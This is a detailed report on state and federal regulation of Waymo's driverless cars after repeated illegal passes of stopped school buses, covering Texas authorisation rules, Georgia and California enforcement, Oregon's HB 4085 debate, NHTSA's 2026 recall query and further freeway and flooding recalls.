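### The state's power to stop the cars

The 2025 law also requires companies to hold a state authorisation before they carry passengers or goods in cars without a human driver. It took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the state's final rules. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* dates those rules to 27 February 2026, which made the requirement enforceable on 28 May. Operating without an authorisation is now a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

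To get an authorisation, a company must declare in writing that its cars are insured and can obey traffic law, record data and come to a safe stop if the system fails. It must also give the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. The department must approve any application that meets these requirements. There is no driving test or fee, and the authorisation does not expire.

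Waymo received its authorisation on 5 May, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a copy of the state's records. One of its cars had passed a bus in Austin six weeks earlier. In the declaration, a company states only that its cars are "capable" of obeying the law, which it can plausibly claim even if they sometimes break it.

Taking an authorisation away for safety reasons is much harder:

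1. The department must determine that a car is not in safe operational condition and that its operation endangers the public.
2. It sends the company a notice with its evidence and allows a reasonable time to correct the problem.
3. The company can avoid a penalty by correcting the problem and certifying how it did so.
4. If the company does not, the department suspends or cancels the authorisation, or restricts how the car may operate.
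5. The company has 10 days to request a review, and the department has another 10 to complete it. Only then does the penalty take effect.
6. The company can next ask for a hearing before a separate state office. If that office does not hold one within 60 days of the department's final determination, the penalty lapses automatically.

(TxDMV's web page counts the 60 days from the department's request for the hearing, but the statute counts them from the determination.)

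The first step, showing that a car endangers the public, is the main obstacle. Under the statute, a car does so only if its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. Serious bodily injury means death or a substantial risk of it, permanent disfigurement, or lasting loss of a bodily function. Since illegal passes rarely kill anyone, it would be hard to show that a few dozen of them were likely to cause such an injury. TxDMV invites complaints about driving that "could" cause serious injury, a looser test, but it can act only under the statute.

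The third step would also have suited Waymo in November 2025, when the company believed its update had worked. If the department had sent a notice that month, Waymo could have certified the update as its correction. Later violations might have shown that the problem remained, but the department would have had to learn of them and then decide that the correction had failed.

The department can immediately suspend a company's authorisation if the company does not report a material change within 30 days or ignores a request for an updated form. It must lift the suspension once it receives the document.

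Texas took no known action against Waymo over the school buses. All 26 known violations happened before the authorisation rules became enforceable. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) announced its public complaint process on 2 June in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), after Austin's violations had apparently stopped. On 1 September the state's record listed 736 active Waymo vehicles and no closed complaints against the company. The record does not include open complaints.

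### Georgia

Atlanta police could fine Waymo by mail, as the vehicles' owner, but not at the roadside. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that a policy introduced in May 2025 required officers who saw a Waymo break a traffic law to write a report instead of a ticket, because the courts could not process citations for driverless cars.

Chris Timmons, an Atlanta lawyer, told WSB-TV that this looked like one set of rules for people and another for robots. Many traffic laws penalise a driver, he said, and "if there's no driver, there's nowhere to cite". An injured person could still sue Waymo, but nobody was injured in the school-bus incidents.

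Two of the legislators who responded had worked on Addy's Law, which raised Georgia's penalties for illegally passing a school bus to a fine of up to $1,000 and possible jail time. The law is named after an eight-year-old whom a driver killed beside a school bus. Representative Clint Crowe told 11 Alive, in remarks that Campus Safety reprinted, that the usual penalties are a fine or a suspended licence, and that a driverless car has no licence to suspend. He thought lawmakers would have to decide who was responsible. School Transportation News reported that he also considered $1,000 too small a fine for a manufacturer.

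State senator Rick Williams, an author of the same law, went further and said that driverless cars "should be stopped until it can be figured out". He wanted the service paused until Waymo could guarantee how its cars would behave around buses, and in December 2025 he was drafting a bill. No company could guarantee that its cars would never misread a stop arm, but a bill could set a standard that Waymo could meet, such as having its cars pass a test with stopped buses or keeping them away from stopped buses until they passed.

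Atlanta's school district made a narrower request, asking Waymo not to offer rides during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Robb Pitts, who chairs the Fulton County commission, also suggested a temporary pause at those times, although he had wanted to make Georgia the "autonomous vehicle capital of the world". The county had no authority over Waymo or Atlanta's streets, according to 41NBC's *Georgia leaders call for action*. As in Austin, these local officials could only make requests, and Waymo did not announce a pause.

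Tennessee lawmakers worked with Waymo on a law that lets police ticket its cars, as NewsChannel 5's *Police in Nashville can now issue Waymo traffic citations under new law* reported about a month after the service arrived in Nashville. Waymo's involvement suggests that it does not object to tickets, which cost it little and spare it a dispute over who was driving.

### California

California divides control of robotaxis between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or operate cars without a driver on public roads. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers in them. Waymo needs permission from both, so either could halt its taxi service. The Teamsters took their demand for an indefinite suspension to the commission, though the DMV is more directly responsible for how the cars drive.

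In 2023 the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor owned by General Motors, after determining that Cruise's cars could not safely operate without a human driver. Cruise never resumed driverless taxi service in the state, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

For years, California had weaker enforcement than Texas against driverless cars that committed ordinary traffic offences. An NBC Bay Area investigation, quoted in Public.Law's *Automated Motor Vehicle Operation*, found that police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation because the citation had to go to an actual driver. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The state finalised its wider rules for testing and deploying driverless cars on 28 April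 2026, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

The notice reports the violation to the DMV, which controls the company's permit, but it carries no fine. In Austin, Waymo paid each ticket, but no state agency had to consider the tickets together. A small fine matters little to a large company, so California's approach could be stronger, provided that the DMV acts when notices accumulate.

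The new notices came too late for the Santa Monica collision, and it is not obvious what violation an officer could have cited. The car was driving below the speed limit for the place where it hit the girl. The officer would have had to argue that 17 mph was too fast for the conditions, and Koopman and Waymo's defenders disagree about whether it was.

California authorities' only known responses to the collision were reviews by state agencies and the Santa Monica police. The city has little direct control over robotaxis, but it has some influence over speed limits near its schools. The collision happened just beyond a 15 mph stretch. Extending that limit along the rest of the school's frontage, if state law allows it there, would slow every driver. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a Waymo travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl.

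The Los Angeles Unified School District told Blad that it had no documented traffic violations by Waymo cars around its buses. That is weak evidence that there were none, since Austin ISD learned of the violations there only from its cameras.

California showed in November 2026 that a regulator can restrict part of a service without closing all of it. State regulators stepped in after two freeway incidents, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every market (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

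### Oregon's debate

The incidents soon became part of arguments in places where Waymo did not yet operate. In late January 2026, Portland city councillor Mitch Green announced on social media that Waymo wanted to come to the city and that he opposed it. He shared a story about the Santa Monica collision with the post, according to BikePortland's *A showdown looms over robotaxis on Portland streets* (2026).

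Oregon's legislature was about to consider House Bill 4085, which would have let companies carry paying passengers in self-driving cars (Brennan, 2026, *HB 4085 -2 Staff Measure Summary*). It would have barred cities from regulating or taxing robotaxi networks or requiring permits for them, and the state's authorisation would have lasted until it was suspended or revoked. The bill resembled the Texas system in both respects, so Austin was relevant to the debate as an example of how that system worked, as well as of how the cars drove.

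The House transport committee received two news articles as written testimony. School Transportation News reported that Austin's violations had continued after the recall, and *NHTSA opens investigation after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child in Santa Monica* (Awan, 2026) covered the collision. The printouts carry times one minute apart on 6 February, so they probably came from the same person.

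Legislators who read both articles got a mixed and partly outdated account. Awan's article included Waymo's estimate for an attentive human driver, so the testimony also contained the company's defence. The same article repeated the early description of a double-parked SUV and gave an older total for Austin than the other article did.

At the hearing on 9 February, Waymo, an industry association and the technology group TechNet registered in support, as did the Epilepsy Foundation Oregon, some of whose members presumably cannot drive. The League of Oregon Cities, a drivers' union and the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, registered in opposition (Oregon Legislature, *Witness Registration*, 2026).

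The bill evidently failed. FastDemocracy's *Relating to autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists no action after the hearing, and NW Examiner's *Waymo is coming. Will Portland be ready?* later described what the bill "would have" done. The incidents gave opponents vivid examples, but there is no good evidence that they decided the outcome. Cities also had reason to oppose losing control of their streets, and drivers were worried about their jobs.

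### A points system for robotaxis

In a January 2026 post, Koopman argued that states should stop taking a "let it rip" approach to driverless cars. A person who broke the school-bus rules dozens of times would probably lose their licence, Koopman wrote, but Texas had taken no visible regulatory action against Waymo. Koopman proposed a system like the points many states add to a driver's record. Repeated dangerous violations would force a company either to stop operating or to remove the situation its cars were mishandling from their operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive.

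Texas law partly supports the comparison. The state must suspend the licence of a "habitual violator", meaning someone with four moving-violation convictions from separate incidents within 12 months, or seven within 24, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 521.292*. Waymo's cars committed 24 violations in about five months.

But Waymo's tickets came from cameras, and camera tickets are not convictions. A person whose car collected 24 of them would owe the same amount as Waymo and could keep driving, so Texas is about as lenient with people as it was with Waymo in the kind of cases recorded in Austin. Koopman's comparison works only for a person whom police officers had stopped and courts had convicted.

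Another difficulty is that a fleet drives much farther than one person. Waymo's Austin fleet committed roughly one known violation for every 260,000 miles up to mid-January. Someone who drives 15,000 miles a year would take about 17 years to cover that distance, and wouldn't lose their licence for passing one school bus in that time. If a state applied the four-in-12-months rule to a whole fleet, almost any large company would eventually exceed the limit, however well its cars drove.

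A fleet-wide suspension is also a far larger penalty than one person's lost licence. It would remove hundreds of cars, leave their passengers to find other transport, and possibly end a company's business in the state. On the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a school-hours pause, a complete shutdown in Austin would also lead to about one additional injury crash every nine days.

These objections are strong against suspending the whole service but much weaker against Koopman's other option, which would leave nearly all of it running. That option also suits the problem, because a company can program its cars to avoid known bus stops at certain times. A court cannot easily order a person to be careful only around buses, which is why a person's licence covers all their driving.

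A violation every 260,000 miles is rare for a single car, but the children at Austin's bus stops were exposed to the whole fleet, which illegally passed a school bus about 1.5 times a week that autumn. A workable system could consider both the rate per mile and the number of violations over time. A few similar violations in a short time would trigger a review and a temporary restriction on driving in that situation, while suspending the whole fleet would require a high rate per mile or a serious injury.

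Texas would need to change its statute to adopt this, because the department can currently restrict a car's operation for unsafe driving only through the serious-injury procedure. The legislature would have to lower that threshold and decide how a company clears its points. A test with stopped buses, followed by a set number of recorded encounters without a violation, would be a better basis for lifting a restriction than a company's announcement that it had updated its cars, such as Waymo's in November 2025.

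Any points system would also depend on detecting violations. Companies would get points mainly in school districts with bus cameras, so they might look safest in districts without them. Koopman suggested that school districts consider installing the cameras when robotaxis arrive. Austin's contractor supplies them at no cost to the district in return for a share of the fines, most of which come from human drivers.

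## November 2026: regulators ask whether the school-bus fix worked

NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query into Waymo's school-bus update, on Friday 6 November 2026 and announced it the following Monday. At the same time it closed PE25013, the preliminary evaluation that began with the Atlanta video, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters. The evaluation took more than a year, against a target of eight months.

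### What NHTSA wants to know

NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing or stop arms out. Most of those it found during the earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for finishing the update. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents.

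An update could completely fix the defect named in the recall without ending the school-bus violations, because Waymo defined that defect narrowly. The recall concerned cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off too soon. Other cars could still fail to recognise a bus, or drive on after a wrong answer from remote assistance, as one did on 12 January.

NHTSA's summary also describes a remedy meant to keep a stopped car in place. The incidents the agency counted may be a broader group, because its earlier evaluation covered every case in which a car passed a bus with its stop arm out, whether or not the car had stopped first. The later incidents could therefore include cars that failed to detect the bus, and those would not show that the recalled fault had returned.

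### How many incidents there were

NHTSA has not published a total. Bot Mutiny, which read the opening document, reports that the agency marked both the total and the manufacturer's count confidential. The only visible figure is eight traffic citations from Austin, which doesn't match any public count for the city. Austin has 26 known violations, 19 from before Waymo finished the update and seven from after.

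The Reuters story on the query in Claims Journal mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. These cannot be the incidents that made NHTSA doubt the fix, because all 25 took place before 17 November 2025. The 19 come from the letter that Austin ISD (2025) sent Waymo that month.

At most ten later incidents are publicly known: seven in Austin and up to three in Atlanta, where the total rose from six to nine by late January. If NHTSA counted all 25 earlier incidents, it must have found at least 26 later ones for the later ones to be a majority. The total would then be at least 51, and at least 16 of the later incidents would never have become public. These minimums would be lower if the agency left out some of the earlier incidents, which is possible given the unexplained figure of eight.

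Waymo itself probably supplied many of the undisclosed incidents, since NHTSA had ordered it to report every one it knew of.

A majority after the update does not necessarily mean that the cars got worse. That depends on when NHTSA stopped counting, which it has not made public. Austin had about 13 weeks of school between 19 August and 17 November 2025. Suppose that nearly all the earlier incidents happened in those weeks:

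- If the count ended around 20 January 2026, when Waymo's answers to the agency were due, the later period contains only about six weeks of school. More incidents in half the time would mean that the weekly number had at least doubled.
- If the count ran until the query opened, the later period contains about 35 weeks of school. A bare majority would then mean that the weekly number had fallen by around 60%. It would have risen only if nearly three-quarters of the incidents came after the update.

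Waymo also had more cars on the road in 2026, so a constant weekly number of incidents would mean fewer per mile. People probably also noticed a larger share of the incidents. By late 2025 Waymo, the school districts and many bystanders were watching for its cars near buses, and they would have caught passes that nobody noticed in August. NHTSA can adjust for some of this if Waymo provided the data the agency requested in December 2025 on how often its cars encountered a stopped bus.

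### "No citations since March"

Waymo responded to the query by saying that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. Neither NHTSA nor Austin ISD appears to have confirmed the claim about citations, but it is consistent with NHTSA's findings because the later incidents could all have happened between mid-November 2025 and March 2026.

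Incidents could also have continued after March without producing a citation. In its information request, NHTSA defined an incident as any alleged pass that Waymo was aware of, including a pass while a bus was only starting to extend its stop arm. Some of those passes may have been legal. Waymo could learn of such a pass from its own monitoring and report it to NHTSA without the police ever contacting the company.

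Police can issue a citation only if someone records the car, they decide that it broke the law, and they have a legal way to ticket a company. Austin meets all three conditions, but many other places do not. A district without cameras depends on a bus driver or bystander to report the car, and California's police had no notice they could issue to a driverless car until July 2026. Waymo's statement is therefore good evidence about Austin but much weaker evidence about its whole fleet, which operated in 14 cities by November.

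The period without citations also includes the summer holiday. About 33 weeks passed between the violation of 25 March and Waymo's statement, but Austin schools were closed for roughly 11 or 12 of them, so the district's buses ran their normal routes for only about 21 weeks.

At the autumn 2025 rate of 1.5 violations a week, the cars would have committed about 30 in these 21 weeks. If the cameras were working and the police were reviewing the footage as before, chance cannot explain a fall from 30 to none. Most of the improvement had already happened by the end of January, though. Only one violation is known from the roughly 18 school weeks between mid-January and the end of May, and at that rate we would expect about one more in 21 weeks. The difference between one and none is too small to show that the cars improved further after March.

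### The school year that began in August 2026

On 17 August, shortly before school resumed in Austin, *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* (Aldis, 2026) covered the city's annual appeal to drivers. News outlets do not appear to have reported any Waymo car passing a school bus since then, in Austin or elsewhere. In the same months of 2025, the district's cameras recorded well over a dozen such incidents.

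The absence of reports may not mean there were no violations. In 2025 the district did not find the August violations until weeks later. The police now know to look for Waymo cars, so a similar delay is less likely, but a violation from late October could still have been awaiting review when Waymo made its statement.

Austin ISD also moved secondary students to "hub" bus stops this year to reduce costs, as Shen (2026) reported on 3 August in *Austin ISD moves to 'hub' bus stops for secondary students*. Univision's *Austin ISD cambiará sus rutas de autobús escolar este año* (2026) explains that buses would go to central stops at designated community locations instead of individual stops on neighbourhood streets.

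A week later the district restored the neighbourhood stops for middle schoolers (Shen, 2026, *Austin ISD restores neighborhood bus stops for middle schoolers*), so the change mainly affects high schools. With fewer high-school stops on residential streets, Waymo's cars may meet fewer stopped buses than they did a year ago, and so have fewer chances to pass one. The effect is probably modest, because younger children still board near their homes, but it would make a comparison between the two autumns slightly too favourable to Waymo.

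### Which cars the query covers

The query covers 2,895 vehicles, which is fewer than the recall it is examining and far fewer than Waymo now has. The numbers that NHTSA and Waymo have given since October 2025 differ mostly because they count different groups of cars:

| Date | Case | Vehicles | Driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First school-bus investigation | 2,000 (estimate) | Fifth generation |
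| December 2025 | School-bus recall | 3,067 | Fifth generation |
| Spring 2026 | Recall over flooded roads | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth |
| November 2026 | School-bus recall query | 2,895 | Fifth generation |
| November 2026 | Two further recalls | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth |

*Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) confirms that all 2,895 cars have the fifth-generation system. That is 172 fewer than in the recall, and neither NHTSA nor Waymo has explained the difference. The most likely reason is that Waymo has since retired some of the recalled cars.

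The difference between 4,488 and 2,895 matters more, because it means the query doesn't cover about 1,600 Waymo cars, over a third of the driverless fleet. These include the sixth-generation vehicles and perhaps some fifth-generation cars that Waymo added after the recall. They also encounter school buses, so if NHTSA finds a problem in software that both generations share, it would have reason to examine them too.

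### What could come of it

A recall query examines whether a fix worked, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that it failed. If NHTSA keeps to its eight-month target, it will finish the query in early July 2027, after the current school year ends.

The agency could conclude that the update cured the recalled fault and that the later incidents had other causes. But another cause could itself be a defect. If cars repeatedly misread the lights on a bus, for example, that would call for a separate recall with its own remedy. Wrong answers from remote assistance would be harder to classify, because NHTSA regulates vehicle equipment. However, its information request to Waymo defined the system under investigation to include parts "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to the driving, which might allow the agency to treat the exchange between car and agent as part of the product.

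If the agency decides that the update was inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or expanded recall. Waymo could also file one before the query ends, as it did in December 2025 while the first investigation was still open. It may have changed the software again since then, so a second recall might only document a fix the cars already have. The recall would still be useful because Waymo would have to describe what went wrong after November 2025, which it has not yet done publicly.

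NHTSA will also have to decide what "adequate" means for driving software. A recalled brake part should not fail in the same way after a mechanic replaces it, so a handful of repeat failures is strong evidence of a bad repair. No software update, however, will make a car respond correctly to every stopped bus. Waymo can argue that a remedy is adequate if it makes violations very rare, or rarer than among human drivers. The agency can answer that a company must remedy a defect regardless of how human drivers perform. It has not announced an acceptable failure rate, and its decision could guide other recalls of driving software.

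### Four more recalls in 2026

The school-bus recall was soon followed by others. Waymo filed at least four more in 2026, all of them about how its cars drive:

| Problem | Recall | Limit on service before a full fix | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into standing water on faster roads | Spring 2026 | Tighter weather limits and map changes by 20 April | Still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall |
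| Entering closed freeway construction zones and continuing at speed | June 2026 | Restricted freeway driving | Rollout began 16 June |
| Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing in them | 19 November 2026 | No freeway driving in the US | Still in development in late November |
| Not staying stopped for hand signals at junctions | 19 November 2026 | None known | Finished 6 November |

In the flooding case, a car could slow down for the water and then drive into it, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement (2026). Waymo first responded by changing where and in what weather its cars operated. The recall report published by NHTSA (2026) lists 3,791 affected cars, all of which had received this interim remedy.

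Waymo also restricted service early in the construction-zone case, when its Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving until the company could find and address the causes. The Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo started updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to a later version of the report from NHTSA (2026).

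The same problem, or a very similar one, came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone. On 10 November, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

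California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones. Weaver reported that by 18 November Waymo had suspended freeway rides in all its markets, although the order applied only in California.

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. As in the original school-bus fault, the car responded correctly at first and then failed to stay stopped. This similarity doesn't show that the two had the same cause, since losing sight of an officer is a different failure from the software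 calculating that the car is in a bus's way.

### Freeways and bus stops

In the newer cases, the cars met situations that are unusual in everyday driving. Events on public roads revealed at least the construction-zone, closed-lane and hand-signal problems. In the flood and freeway cases, Waymo then kept its cars out of those situations while its engineers worked on the software.

The school-bus case fits this pattern only in part. Waymo discovered the problem on public roads and updated the software, but it never announced an interim limit. Stopped school buses are also common. Waymo said its cars met school buses thousands of times a week, so it had far more opportunity to test and monitor this behaviour than with flooded roads.

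Austin ISD had asked for such a limit in November 2025. Waymo refused then and, as Axios reported, again on 5 December.

There are good reasons to treat freeways differently. A car that enters a work zone at freeway speed can easily kill someone, while the passes in Austin involved slower cars and injured nobody. Freeways are also simple to exclude, because they are fixed on the map and a car can usually reach the same destination on other roads. School buses stop on ordinary streets, which are harder to avoid.

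These points are weaker against Koopman's narrower proposal to route cars around scheduled stops, which also needs only a map and a timetable. The violation on 1 December, four days before Waymo turned down the request again, made the company's confidence in the update harder to justify.

Regulators' powers explain some of the difference. California could ban freeway driving within days, while Texas had no enforceable permit to restrict at the time. But Waymo appears to have imposed the spring limits without an order from regulators, so it was willing to give up some service when it judged the risk high enough. It has not explained why it didn't judge the risk high enough when its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

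Even in the freeway cases, Waymo was not always cautious. It went back to freeways nine days after it started installing the June update, and its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. It suspended freeway driving nationwide only after California had acted, by which time there had been at least 11 such incidents. NHTSA does not appear to have opened a recall query into the June remedy, although the case for one looks similar, since Waymo considered the software fix good enough and its cars then repeated the behaviour the fix was supposed to prevent.
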